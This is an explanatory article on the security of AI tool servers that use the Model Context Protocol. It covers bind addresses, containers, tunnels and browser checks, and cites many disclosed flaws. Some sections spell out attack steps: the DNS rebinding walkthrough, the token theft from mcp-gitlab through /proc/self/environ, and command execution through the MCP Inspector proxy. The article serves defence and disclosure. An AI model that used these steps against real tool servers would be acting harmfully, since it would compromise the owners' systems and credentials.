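# Authentication between AI clients and tool servers on shared networks

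## AI clients, tool servers and the networks they share

A tool server is a program that offers functions for AI applications to call, such as a database query or a shell command. A language model on its own produces only text, but it can use tool servers to look up a customer's order, edit a file or start a software release. Most AI applications and tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP sets the format of the calls and their results.

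Some tool servers run as a private part of the application that uses them. Others listen on a network port, a number between 1 and 65,535 that the operating system uses to pass an incoming connection to the right program. Office and data-centre machines usually sit in network segments, groups of machines that can open connections to one another without passing a filter. If a tool server on such a segment listens on a port that the other machines can reach and does not check credentials, every one of those machines can run its tools without having to bypass any protection.

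The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 2026-07-28. The project plans to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to a schedule it published in November 2026.

### One call, from the model to the database and back

Suppose an employee asks a chat application whether order 5512 has shipped. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application is the host. The host creates one client for each tool server in its configuration, and each client is a component that connects only to its own server. MCP's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the code editor Visual Studio Code, which starts one client for the error-tracking service Sentry and another for a server that works on local files.

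Before the employee typed anything, the client had sent the tool server a `tools/list` request, and the server had returned the name, description and expected inputs of each tool. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one catalogue and puts it before the model. The model can therefore see that a tool named `query_orders` exists and that it takes an order number, and it answers the employee's question, for the moment, by producing a request for that tool. It opens no connection itself. The host intercepts the request, finds the client that belongs to the right server, and may stop to ask the employee for permission. The client then sends this message:

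```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.internal:8000
Mcp-Name: query_orders
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_orders",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "5512" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
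      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The upper part is an ordinary web request. Its HTTP `Host` header gives the tool server's address and port and is unrelated to MCP hosts. The lower part follows JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format for asking another program to run a function, and its `id` lets the client match the response to its request. Three headers repeat values from the body so that equipment between the client and server can route the call without reading the body. If the server detects a mismatch between these headers and the body, it must reject the request.

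The `_meta` block contains the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports. A client should normally include its own name and version as well, but this information is self-reported and unverified. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that implementations should not rely on it for security decisions. The message above therefore contains no evidence of who sent it. If a server requires such evidence, the client sends it in an additional HTTP header.

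On receiving the call, the tool server checks the input and opens a connection of its own, this time to the orders database. The database is the back-end service, and it has never heard of the employee, the model or the host. It accepts the connection because the tool server presents a database password from its own configuration. The row comes back, and the tool server wraps it up for the client:

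```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Order 5512 left the warehouse on 3 December." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds the text to the model's context, and the model writes its reply to the employee.

The back-end service checks the tool server's credential regardless of who prompted the call, so any program that can get the tool server to act can use that credential's rights. The permission prompt appears in the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, which is sound advice for the employee's application but doesn't stop a program that bypasses the application and posts the same message directly to port 8000.

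### Child processes and network services

MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying these messages. A message means the same thing on both, but the transports differ in who can send one.

With stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the tool server as a child process on the same machine. The client writes messages to the child's input and reads answers from its output, one per line. This does not open a network port. The operating system sets up the two channels when the process starts, and normally only the parent holds the other ends. A stdio server can therefore omit authentication of its caller, which is the program that launched it. If the server needs credentials for a back-end service, it reads them from its environment, the settings a process receives when it starts.

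This protection comes from the channel, not the messages. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the same line-by-line format works unchanged over a TCP connection, the usual kind of connection between networked machines. A developer who puts a small relay in front of a stdio server so that a colleague can use it too leaves every message intact but removes the only restriction on who can call the server.

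With Streamable HTTP, by contrast, the tool server runs as an independent process, perhaps for months, and many clients may use it at once. Clients send each message as a separate HTTP POST request to a single web address. The server replies with either one JSON object or a stream that can report progress before the final result. Whether it runs on the same laptop as the client or on the other side of the world, the server listens on a port, and the address it binds to determines which machines can reach that port. The server can tell clients apart only by what they send, because it didn't start them and they didn't start it.

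MCP's early users mostly relied on the first arrangement. At launch, Anthropic's desktop application ran servers as processes and exchanged JSON-RPC messages with them over standard input and output (stdio), as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), also defined an HTTP transport for network servers, with a warning that a server running locally should accept connections only from its own machine. In *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports*, Van Gent and Smith (2025), two maintainers of the transport work, recalled that quite a few of the first users connected to local servers over stdio, and that demand for remote servers grew as MCP became the usual way to link models with other software. This shift was more a change in how people used the protocol than in what it allowed. Streamable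 HTTP replaced the older HTTP transport in March 2025. By the end of that year, some company deployments were approaching millions of requests a day.

It is harder to say how many tool servers now listen on a port. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the MCP developer kits above 400 million a month, four times the figure at the start of the year. This is good evidence of growth, but a poor guide to the number of listening servers, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and download counts don't show which transport the finished program uses.

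### Requests without a session

Until July 2026, a client had to send an `initialize` message before it could call a tool over HTTP. Under the previous protocol version, 2025-11-25, this message contained the client's protocol version, name and capabilities. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client then had to include in a header on every later request.

Sessions caused trouble for operators of busy services, which run several copies of the same server behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them. A session tied a client to the copy that had issued the session ID, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions. The 2026-07-28 revision dropped both the opening exchange and the session ID. In a May 2026 comparison on the Model Context Protocol blog, one request replaces the two needed under the old version, and any copy of the server can process it.

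Removing the session did not remove a layer of security. A server that required no credentials gave a session ID to any program that sent `initialize`, so the ID showed only that a caller had called before, not who it was. With statelessness, a server may no longer use earlier requests on a connection to identify the client, even if the connection has stayed open. Each request must therefore carry its own credential, and the server has to check it every time. If the server makes no check, a single POST is now enough to run a tool, and a caller who does not know the tools' names can get them with `tools/list`.

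Some tools still need to remember information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server now returns a handle, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument on the next call. Under the guidance in the Model Context Protocol specification, an authenticated server should check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. A server without authentication can't make this check, so anyone who knows the basket number can use the basket. The best such a server can do is make the number long, random and short-lived.

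Some older servers that rely on sessions are still in use, and clients can connect to them by falling back to the old opening exchange. A network in late 2026 may well contain both these and newer servers.

### Credentials and certificates

Authentication means checking who a caller or a server is. Authorization means deciding what an identified caller may do. For example, the orders server might let one client read orders and another cancel them. MCP's documents cover both under "authorization", which can confuse a reader looking for authentication.

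A bearer token is a string of characters that works as a credential for anyone who holds it. The client sends the token in an HTTP header with each request, and a thief who copies it can use it until it expires. MCP recommends that clients obtain tokens through OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing them, but a server may also accept fixed keys or a custom scheme.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts a connection so that machines along the way can't read the traffic or alter it unnoticed. It also lets the client confirm that it has reached the right server. The server presents a certificate, a file in which an issuer the client trusts states that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, and then proves that it holds the matching private key. On most websites, TLS authenticates only the server. A tool server with a valid certificate and an encrypted connection may therefore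 still run its tools for anyone who connects. Mutual TLS authenticates the client as well, by requiring it to have a certificate too.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require a tool server to use any of this. Under its *Streamable HTTP* transport, servers "should" authenticate all connections, and in internet standards "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason. The page on tools has one stricter rule, that servers "must" implement proper access controls, but it does not define those controls. The same page includes the advice on handles for servers that have no authentication, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. Whoever writes or installs the server decides whether to use authentication, and that person may have had only a quick trial on their own machine in mind.

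### A segment of 40 machines

In an invented example, a small company has one network segment with 40 machines. Three run AI clients, and four others each run one tool server over Streamable HTTP. The remaining 33 run neither. They are laptops, printers, a meeting-room screen and a test machine left on by mistake. Each tool server stores a credential for one back-end system, and the company intends each client machine to use exactly two of the servers.

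| Tool server | What its tools do | Credential it stores | Client machines meant to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Look up and change customer orders | Password for the orders database | 1 and 2 |
| Files | Read and write shared documents | Key for the document store | 1 |
| Tickets | Read and answer support requests | Key for the help-desk system | 2 and 3 |
| Releases | Start and roll back software releases | Key for the deployment system | 3 |

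The last column adds up to six client-server pairs, which are all the tool traffic the company wants. However, 39 other machines on the segment can try to open a connection to each of the four tool servers, which makes 4 × 39 = 156 possible pairs. Besides the six wanted pairs, another six connect an AI client to a server it has no reason to use, such as client machine 1 and the releases server. Twelve connect one tool server's machine to another tool server, and the other 132 start from machines that run neither AI clients nor tool servers. The network does not filter any of these connections, so whether a call from the meeting-room screen succeeds depends only on the address where the tool server listens and what it requires of a caller.

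## Which machines and processes can reach a tool server

To accept network connections, a server program asks the operating system to let it listen on a port and an address, called the bind address. A machine has an address on each network it joins, whether by cable, Wi-Fi or VPN. Every machine also has the loopback address 127.0.0.1, usually written `localhost`, which refers to the machine itself. The operating system passes a connection to the server only if the caller directed it to an address the server has bound.

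Suppose the machine that runs the orders server has the address 192.168.1.20 on the company's segment and 10.8.0.5 on a VPN. If no firewall intervenes, the choice of bind address has these effects:

| Bind address | Connections the server accepts | Other machines on the segment that can connect |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 | From programs on the same machine | 0 of 39 |
| 192.168.1.20 | To the machine's address on the segment | 39 of 39 |
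| 0.0.0.0 | To any IPv4 address of the machine, the VPN address included | 39 of 39, plus machines on the VPN |

The IPv6 equivalent of 0.0.0.0 is `::`. On many systems, a server listening on `::` also accepts IPv4 connections, according to Flavio Copes' programming lesson *Choose a listening address*.

None of these settings can give the company a server that client machines 1 and 2 can call but the meeting-room screen can't. The operating system compares the bind address with a connection's destination and ignores the sender, so the server is open either to the whole segment or to none of it. A laptop gets a new address on each network it joins, so a server bound to its address on one network fails to start on the next, while a server bound to 0.0.0.0 starts on any network. A developer who picks 0.0.0.0 for that reason also opens the server to every network the laptop joins later.

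### Defaults in code

Many servers are exposed because their code doesn't specify a bind address. In Node.js, the usual runtime for JavaScript servers, a call such as `listen(3080)` starts a server, and the address is an optional second argument. If the developer leaves it out, the server listens on `::` where IPv6 is available and on `0.0.0.0` otherwise, according to the Node.js *Net* documentation.

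That omission caused CVE-2026-54504 (a CVE number is the public identifier of a known software flaw). The flaw affected `@andrea9293/mcp-documentation-server`, a tool server that manages a collection of documents. Version 1.13.0 automatically started a web interface on port 3080, which listened on every interface and asked for no credentials. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54504* (2026), an entry in the code-hosting company's database of flaws, includes the test that the finder ran through the machine's LAN address: list the documents, add one, read it, search the collection and delete the document again. Every step worked. The security company SecureLayer7 traced the flaw to a single call, which version 1.13.1 corrected:

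```js
app.listen(PORT)               // 1.13.0
app.listen(PORT, HOST, ...)    // 1.13.1
```

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54504* describes a patch that takes `HOST` from a new setting, `WEB_HOST`, which defaults to 127.0.0.1. The patch adds no login, so setting `WEB_HOST` back to 0.0.0.0 restores the old exposure. For that case, SecureLayer7 suggests putting a proxy that checks credentials in front of the port.

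The open port in this case belonged to a web page for managing documents and was unrelated to MCP messages. A tool server that communicates with its client over stdio can still open a port for another purpose, and an administrator who checks only the transport setting will miss it.

GitLab MCP Server, which acts on the code-hosting platform with its operator's access token, omitted the same argument. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44895*, versions before 0.6.0 called `httpServer.listen(port)` without an address and had no authentication. A library can also set an unsafe default. Aikido (2025), a security company, lists versions 0.8.0 to 1.9.0 of `mcp`, a Python package for building MCP software, as binding local servers to 0.0.0.0. Developers who used those versions without setting an address therefore opened their servers to the network. Version 1.9.1, from May 2025, changed the default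 to localhost.

A month later, Backslash Security named the problem NeighborJack. Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025), in *Threat Research*, analysed the code of thousands of public MCP servers meant to run on a user's own machine, about half of those then available. Virtualization Review's *MCP Servers Hit by 'NeighborJack' Vulnerability and More* reports a sample of more than 7,000. The most common weakness, with hundreds of cases, was code that explicitly bound the server to 0.0.0.0. Dozens of servers let a caller run arbitrary commands on the host. Several had both faults, so a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi could take over the user's laptop without logging in.

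Naamnih and Ginzburg counted hundreds of servers by reading code, not by scanning networks. These programs would listen on every interface once started, but the count doesn't show how many people ran them or behind which firewalls. It may also understate the amount of careless code, because it covers only servers that explicitly name 0.0.0.0 and leaves out calls like `app.listen(PORT)`, which listen on every interface without naming an address.

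### Containers

A container is an isolated environment in which a program runs with its own files and network addresses, including its own loopback address, 127.0.0.1. PythonSpeed's *Connection refused?* shows what usually happens when a developer starts a web server on 127.0.0.1 inside a container and opens the same address in a browser on the host machine. The browser gets an error because the two loopback addresses belong to different network stacks. The common remedy is to bind the server to 0.0.0.0 inside the container and then tell Docker, the most widely used container software, to publish the port on the host.

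Binding to 0.0.0.0 inside a container is fairly harmless until the port is published. With the option `-p 3002:3002`, Docker forwards port 3002 on all of the host's addresses, which Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls "insecure by default". Using `-p 127.0.0.1:3002:3002` instead limits the port to the host. Publishing on one of the host's network addresses does not always limit access to that network. If a host with two network cards forwards packets between networks, a machine on one network can reach a port published only on the other by routing its traffic through the host.

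The tool server `@zereight/mcp-gitlab` manages GitLab projects with the owner's access token. In versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.20, its `HOST` setting defaulted to 0.0.0.0. Aikido (2025) warned in a December notice that any attacker on the same local network could connect in HTTP mode and use the token's permissions. The attacker did not need to know the token, because the server attached it to its requests to GitLab. Version 2.0.21 fixed this in the code, but a container setup can undo the fix.

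The project also supplied a ready-made Docker configuration, however, and that configuration published `3002:3002`. It ran the server over MCP's older HTTP transport, for which the project had written no authentication. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* describes what followed for anyone who could reach the port. The caller could run more than a hundred tools. One of them, `upload_markdown`, took a file path, read the file and attached it to a GitLab project, and it accepted any path. A caller could therefore

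1. ask the tool to upload `/proc/self/environ`, the file in which Linux shows a process its own environment settings,
2. download the attachment from GitLab, and
3. read the owner's token in it.

Once the caller had the token, the caller could access GitLab directly, without the tool server. Changing the port or shutting down the server would not have blocked that access, so the owner had to revoke the token.

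Pluto Security found the flaw and reported it privately on 8 March 2026. Version 2.1.27, released on 22 June, fixed it. The package had over 200,000 downloads, although that figure does not measure how many people used the Docker configuration. The same release closed another route to the token. If an operator had switched on `ENABLE_DYNAMIC_API_URL`, a caller could name any host in a request header, and the server would send its next GitLab request there with the token attached. The server now checks the host against a list.

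Version 2.1.27 publishes the port on 127.0.0.1 only. It also refuses to start the older transport on any other address unless the operator sets a token for callers or sets `SSE_DANGEROUSLY_ALLOW_UNAUTHENTICATED_REMOTE=true`. The refusal is the more useful of the two fixes, because a safe default address protects only those who keep it, and people who run a tool server for their colleagues have to change it.

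A port can be open to other containers without being published. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, containers on the same user-defined bridge network, a virtual network that an administrator creates on one host, "effectively expose all ports to each other". If a company puts its public web shop and its orders tool server on one such network, an attacker who breaks into the shop can call the tools, even though a scan of the host from outside finds no tool server. Containers can also call programs that run directly on the host, and they can normally reach a host service bound to 0.0.0.0 even from a network that Docker has marked as internal.

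Before Docker Engine 28.0.0, machines on the same network switch as the host could reach ports published only to localhost, and sometimes ports that had not been published at all. Docker explained when it fixed this that the host had to forward packets, its firewall had to accept forwarded traffic by default, and the other machine had to send its traffic to the container's internal address. Docker often enabled packet forwarding on the host itself.

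### VPNs and tunnels

SecureLayer7 lists the ordinary LAN, VPNs, shared Wi-Fi and Docker bridges as routes to the documentation server. A VPN connection gives the machine another address, where a server already listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections without a restart. An employee who starts a tool server at home and later joins the company VPN may therefore expose its tools to the company network, although many VPNs do not let other machines open connections to a laptop.

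A tunnel can expose a server that is bound correctly. The tunnel program runs on the same machine as the tool server and keeps a connection open to some outside machine. When a remote caller connects there, the program opens a new local connection to the tool server and copies the data across. Developers use tunnels to show work to a colleague, or to let an AI application in the cloud call a server on their desk. With the remote-login program SSH, one command is enough:

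```sh
ssh -R 8000:127.0.0.1:8000 build-host
```

Programs on `build-host` can now reach the tool server through the tunnel by connecting to port 8000 on that machine. The server is still bound to 127.0.0.1, so it will pass any check of bind addresses. The tunnel program makes the final connection to the server, so remote calls also arrive from 127.0.0.1 and the server's log shows every caller as local.

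### Other programs on the same machine

Even without a tunnel, a localhost port is open to other processes on the same machine. *Re*, a post on the PostgreSQL mailing list pgsql-general, notes that on most operating systems any local process can try to connect to a database's localhost port, so security depends on the password. A tool server without authentication lacks that protection. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* likewise warns that other processes on the user's machine may be able to reach a local server.

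Before version 1.0.216, OpenCode, an open-source AI coding agent, automatically started an HTTP server that required no credentials. Any local process could use the server to run shell commands with the user's privileges, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Websites could also reach the server.

A hostile program running under the user's own account can usually read the user's files, including the tool server's configuration and the credential in it. On a personal laptop, an open localhost port therefore adds little to what such a program can do. An open port gives a hostile program more on a shared build machine or a remote-desktop server, where file permissions keep one user out of another's files but do not apply to a TCP port. The same is true when the program runs in a sandbox with few rights to files but full access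 to the network. In both cases, the tool server gives the program access that the operating system had withheld.

The server can't tell these callers apart by source address. Any program that connects to 127.0.0.1 normally has 127.0.0.1 as its source address too, whoever started it. The source address is little more useful for connections from other machines. When a container's traffic leaves its host, Docker by default replaces the container's address with the host's (masquerading), so ten containers on client machine 1 all appear to the server as client machine 1. A rule that admits this machine to the orders server admits everything else running there as well as the AI client.

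PostgreSQL has a setting called `trust`, under which it accepts connections without a password. The manual says this suits TCP connections only if the administrator trusts every user on every machine that the rules allow to connect. A tool server without authentication requires the same trust, but usually no one has considered this.

A client can also connect to an impostor server. On Linux only the administrator account can open ports below 1024, so a local client can rely on the identity of a server on one of those ports, as Fedora's *Authentication and Authorization* explains. Tool servers tend to use higher ports, such as 3002 or 8000. If the orders server crashes, another user on the machine can start a program on port 8000 and receive the calls meant for the server, along with any credentials they contain.

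### The three transport rules

The current specification has three security rules for servers that use Streamable HTTP. Model Context Protocol words them as follows:

1. Servers "**MUST** validate the `Origin` header on all incoming connections". If the header is present and invalid, they MUST respond with the HTTP error 403.
2. A server running locally "**SHOULD** bind only to localhost (127.0.0.1)", so the rule advises against 0.0.0.0 there.
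3. "Servers **SHOULD** implement proper authentication for all connections."

The rules on `Origin` and localhost were already in the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), with the same split between MUST and SHOULD.

The only mandatory rule is that a server must check the `Origin` header, which browsers use to identify the website a request came from. The check is meant to stop DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a web page call a server on the visitor's own machine. It may not stop a script on the meeting-room screen, because the script can leave the header out, and the server has to return an error only when the header is present and invalid. A server can therefore follow this rule and still run its tools for all 39 neighbours. The two rules that would prevent this are recommendations, and the one about localhost applies only to servers "running locally", which excludes a server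 meant for colleagues.

Network-AI is a program that coordinates several AI agents. Before version 5.1.3, its MCP endpoint bound to 0.0.0.0 (every network interface) by default and ran every tool call it received, without checking the `Origin` header, a token or anything else. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42856* (2026), a caller could use this flaw, CVE-2026-42856, to read and change the running system's configuration, start agents, create and revoke security tokens, and adjust budget ceilings. Version 5.1.3 fixed it. The entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, also titled *CVE-2026-42856* (2026), marks every earlier release as affected but doesn't identify the commit that introduced the flaw, so the oldest releases may be listed more out of caution than because of testing.

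Five weeks after OSV's record appeared, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48814* (2026) showed that callers still needed no credential in version 5.7.1. A repair in version 5.4.5 had limited which websites could read the server's responses. The server also had a setting for a shared secret by then, but its default was an empty string, and the function that checked callers began with this line:

```js
if (!this._opts.secret) return true;
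```

If the operator had set no secret, the server accepted calls from anyone. A researcher sent the 5.7.1 server a call without credentials, and it ran the tool that changes the configuration. All 22 tools were open in this way. An attacker on another machine could now call them only if the operator had chosen a network address for the server, or if another program on the host could be made to send the request. When an operator chose a network address, the server printed a warning but still started. Version 5.7.2 fixed the flaw.

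A recurring design makes authentication optional and leaves it off by default. The command-line version of mcp-router, which puts many MCP servers behind one port, required a token only if the operator set a flag. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-81094* (2026), versions before 0.6.3 listened on every interface by default and exposed all the servers behind them. The router could therefore make a server reachable from the network even if the server's developer had kept it off.

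### Doing without a port

If the AI client and the tool server run on the same machine, they may not need a TCP port. The Model Context Protocol advises developers of local servers to use stdio, or to restrict access to an HTTP server with a token or a channel such as a Unix domain socket. Naamnih and Ginzburg also prefer stdio for local tools.

Neighbouring machines and other local users cannot connect to a server over stdio, but each server process can serve only one client, on the same machine. The client starts the server by running a command from its configuration, and the server runs with the client's privileges unless someone restricts it. An attacker who can add a line to that configuration can run any command as the user. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full and get the user's approval before running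 it.

A Unix domain socket connects programs on one machine and is identified by a file path instead of a network address and port. Several clients can use it at once, and the server can keep running between calls. File permissions control who can connect. Fedora notes that if other users cannot write to the socket's path, they also cannot impersonate the server. The server can ask the operating system which user account is calling, and the caller cannot forge the answer. Bernstein pointed out, in a comparison of ways for local programs to submit requests, that the function for identifying the caller differs between systems. On Windows, named pipes serve the same purpose as Unix domain sockets.

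A socket can be open to more users and programs than intended. In Node.js, setting the options `readableAll` and `writableAll` gives every user on the machine access. An administrator may be tempted to set them after starting the server as root and finding that ordinary users can't connect. Linux also has abstract sockets, whose names do not appear in the file system, so file permissions can't protect them. Even where file permissions apply, they don't separate programs running under the same user account. If the browser, the AI client and an untrusted game on a laptop all run under one account, the game can open the socket as easily as the client can.

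Compatibility is the larger obstacle. MCP's standard transports don't include Unix domain sockets, and a client built to take a web address may have no way to open a socket path. Developers who control both the client and the server can add socket support, but those who publish a server for everyone's clients can't assume the clients will have it.

Neither channel reaches another machine, which is their most important property for the company with 40 machines. The company could replace its four network servers with tool servers that run over stdio, each on the same machine as the client that uses it. The six wanted client-server pairs would become six server processes on three machines, and the 156 possible network connections would disappear. But each process needs the credential for its back end. The four credentials, each now stored on one server machine, would become six copies on the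 machines where employees read e-mail and browse the web, and client machine 3 would store the credential for the deployment system.

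## How a web page can call a server that listens only on localhost

A web browser can connect to a server bound to 127.0.0.1 because it runs on the same machine. It also runs scripts from the sites its user visits, and those scripts can make it send requests to `http://127.0.0.1:8000` as easily as to a public website. If the user opens a page containing an attacker's script, the attacker can send requests to the server without prior access to the machine or its network segment.

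### What the same-origin rule stops

A web address's origin consists of its scheme (`http` or `https`), hostname and port. As GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* shows, two addresses that differ only in their path share an origin, but the `http` and `https` versions of a site do not. Under the same-origin rule, a script may read a response only from its own origin, unless the responding server grants permission in a header. This permission system is called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS).

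The rule mostly restricts reading replies from other origins. Browsers have always let a page on one site load images from another and submit forms to it, so they send plain GET requests and form-like POST requests across origins without asking the server first. The script can't read the reply, but the server may already have acted on the request, and an attacker who only wants to delete a file doesn't need the reply.

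Before sending a request that a web form couldn't make, the browser sends a preflight, a short query about whether the server accepts such requests from that origin. The `query_orders` call shown earlier needs one because it contains JSON and headers such as `Mcp-Method`. If the tool server doesn't grant permission, the browser never sends the call. The headers that MCP now requires therefore give some protection as a side effect. This protection is weaker on servers that still support old clients, because MCP lets those servers accept requests without the version header.

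A server can also let pages from any origin read its replies. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34237 MCP Java SDK has a Hardcoded Wildcard CORS* records that the official Java SDK for MCP did this through a hardcoded header, which versions 0.83.0, 1.0.1 and 1.1.1 removed.

### DNS rebinding

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates hostnames into network addresses. DNS rebinding uses it to make a local server look like part of the attacker's website, so the browser does not apply its cross-origin protections. The steps below follow van Ieperen's master's thesis on browser defences, *Local Network Access Standard* (2026), with a tool server on port 8000 as the target.

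1. The attacker controls the domain `attacker.example` and its DNS server, and serves a page at `http://attacker.example:8000`.
2. A user opens the page. The DNS server returns the attacker's public address and marks the answer as valid for a very short time.
3. A script on the page waits until that answer has expired and then sends another request to `http://attacker.example:8000`.
4. The browser looks up the name again, and this time the DNS server returns 127.0.0.1.
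5. The browser connects to port 8000 on the user's own machine and delivers the request to the tool server.

The browser compares origins by scheme, hostname and port, which are the same as before, and ignores the change of IP address. It therefore sends no preflight and lets the script read the reply. The page can then request `tools/list`, choose a tool, call it and use the result in its next call.

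The DNS server could also return 192.168.1.20, the orders server's address on the company's segment. An employee's browser would then pass calls from a public page to the orders server, even though the company's firewall hides it from the internet. Binding the server to localhost does not prevent the attack, and binding it to the segment lets an attacker carry out the attack through a browser on any machine there.

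HTTPS normally defeats rebinding because the browser expects a certificate for `attacker.example`, which the orders server can't present. But many local servers use plain HTTP.

The technique is much older than MCP. Van Ieperen recounts that the researcher Tavis Ormandy used it in 2017 against the file-sharing program Transmission. A web page could change the program's settings, including a command to run whenever a download finished.

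### The flaw in MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official tool for testing tool servers. It has two parts, a web interface on port 6274 and a proxy on port 6277 that connects the interface to the server under test. If that server uses stdio, the proxy starts it as a child process, using the command in the interface's request.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate the interface. Any program that could send the proxy a request could choose the command, and the proxy ran it with the developer's privileges. The security company Tenable confirmed this with a command that only paused for ten seconds. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. At the time, developers were downloading the tool more than 38,000 times a week.

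*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025), Oligo Security's disclosure, showed how a hostile web page could attack a developer who followed the official quickstart guide. The command `mcp dev` started the proxy in the background. If the developer then opened the page, its script could make the proxy run any command, and so steal files or install a backdoor. An ordinary cross-origin request was enough, because the command ran whether or not the page could read the reply. DNS rebinding also worked. Lumelsky sent the request to 0.0.0.0, an address through which Chromium and Firefox still let public pages reach the local machine.

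Other machines on the network could send the proxy commands directly, without a browser, because it called `app.listen(PORT)` with no address. The same omission exposed the documentation server.

Lumelsky reported the flaw to Anthropic on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had done so on 26 March. GitLab credits Rémy Marot of Tenable. Version 0.14.1 changed three defaults:

- The proxy requires a session token, a random string that it prints when it starts.
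- Both parts listen only on localhost.
- The proxy accepts browser requests only from the interface's own localhost origins.

The second change keeps out neighbouring machines, and the third keeps out other websites. The token also protects against other programs on the same machine if they can't read it. A developer can turn the token off with `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH=true`, which lets those programs choose commands again. Some projects install their own copy of the Inspector, so Lumelsky advised developers to upgrade those copies as well as the machine-wide one.

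### Checking Origin and Host

A tool server can recognise most requests from hostile pages by two headers that the browser sets and a page's script can't change. `Host` contains the hostname and port of the requested URL. `Origin` contains the origin of the page that made the request.

Suppose the orders server runs on an employee's machine. It allows the hosts `localhost:8000` and `127.0.0.1:8000`, and one origin, `http://localhost:6274`, for a local web interface. An AI client on the same machine sends this request, shortened here to the relevant lines:

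```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: localhost:8000
Mcp-Method: tools/call
```

A page that has rebound its hostname produces this one:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: attacker.example:8000
Origin: http://attacker.example:8000
Mcp-Method: tools/call
```

The server handles each of them as follows:

1. It compares `Host` with its list of hosts. The client's request passes. The page's request fails, and the server returns the error 403 without running anything.
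2. If there is an `Origin` header, it compares the whole value with its list of origins. The client's request has no such header, as is usual for programs that aren't browsers, so it passes.
3. It reads the body and runs the tool.

Checking both `Host` and `Origin` is useful. When a page calls `http://localhost:8000` directly, without rebinding, `Host` is correct and only `Origin` shows where the request came from. After rebinding, the browser treats the server as the page's own origin and leaves `Origin` out of GET requests, so only `Host` reveals them. MCP's current transport accepts calls only by POST, but older servers also used GET.

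The server needs a fixed list for the comparison. Checking that `Origin` and `Host` agree would not help, because after rebinding both contain the attacker's domain name. Accepting partial matches is also unsafe. Van Ieperen describes ASUS driver software that accepted any origin containing `driverhub.asus.com`, so an attacker could use a longer domain name that started with that text.

### Defaults in the official kits

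MCP's specification already required servers to validate `Origin`, but for a long time the official kits left this to developers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* and *CVE-2025-66414* (both 2 December 2025) treat the lack of default validation in the Python and TypeScript kits as a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) does the same for the Go kit, and OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) covers the missing `Host` check in the Rust kit.

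| Kit | First version with protection by default | Where the default applies |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1.23.0 | Servers created with `FastMCP()` on 127.0.0.1 or localhost |
| TypeScript | 1.24.0 | Servers created with `createMcpExpressApp()` on localhost |
| Go | 1.4.0 | Requests that arrive through a loopback address |
| Rust | 1.4.0 | All HTTP requests |

Developers who assemble a server from the lower-level parts of the Python or TypeScript kit have to add the check themselves, because upgrading the kit does not protect those servers.

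In *feat*, pcarleton (2026) wanted to protect existing servers built with the Go kit without any change to their code. When a connection arrives on the local address 127.0.0.1 or its IPv6 equivalent, the kit requires `Host` to name localhost too. This works even for a server that listens on 0.0.0.0, but only for its loopback traffic, so a page that rebinds its name to 192.168.1.20 gets past the check. The check can also reject legitimate traffic, for example from a proxy on the same machine that forwards requests with their original `Host`. The operator then has to either make the proxy rewrite the header or turn the protection off.

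The Rust kit's default list of allowed `Host` values contains only `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1`, and the server applies it to requests on every address. The list would stop the rebinding attack on 192.168.1.20, but it would also block the company's own clients from calling `orders.internal:8000` until the operator adds that name. Version 1.4.0 did not check `Origin`. OSV records the `Origin` check as a later addition that isn't needed against rebinding, because a browser can't forge `Host`. That is correct, but a direct request to localhost has a valid `Host`, so without an `Origin` check the server still depends on the browser's preflight.

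The Java kit began to validate `Origin` in version 1.0.0. According to GCVE's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026), servers built on some frameworks, such as Spring AI, already had the check.

A server built without the official kits may include the check but block nothing by default. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes a server that gained a list of allowed hosts in version 0.25.0, alongside its list of allowed origins. Both lists default to `*`, which allows everything. The developers chose this default to avoid breaking existing installations, and the server prints a warning when it starts.

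### What browsers now restrict

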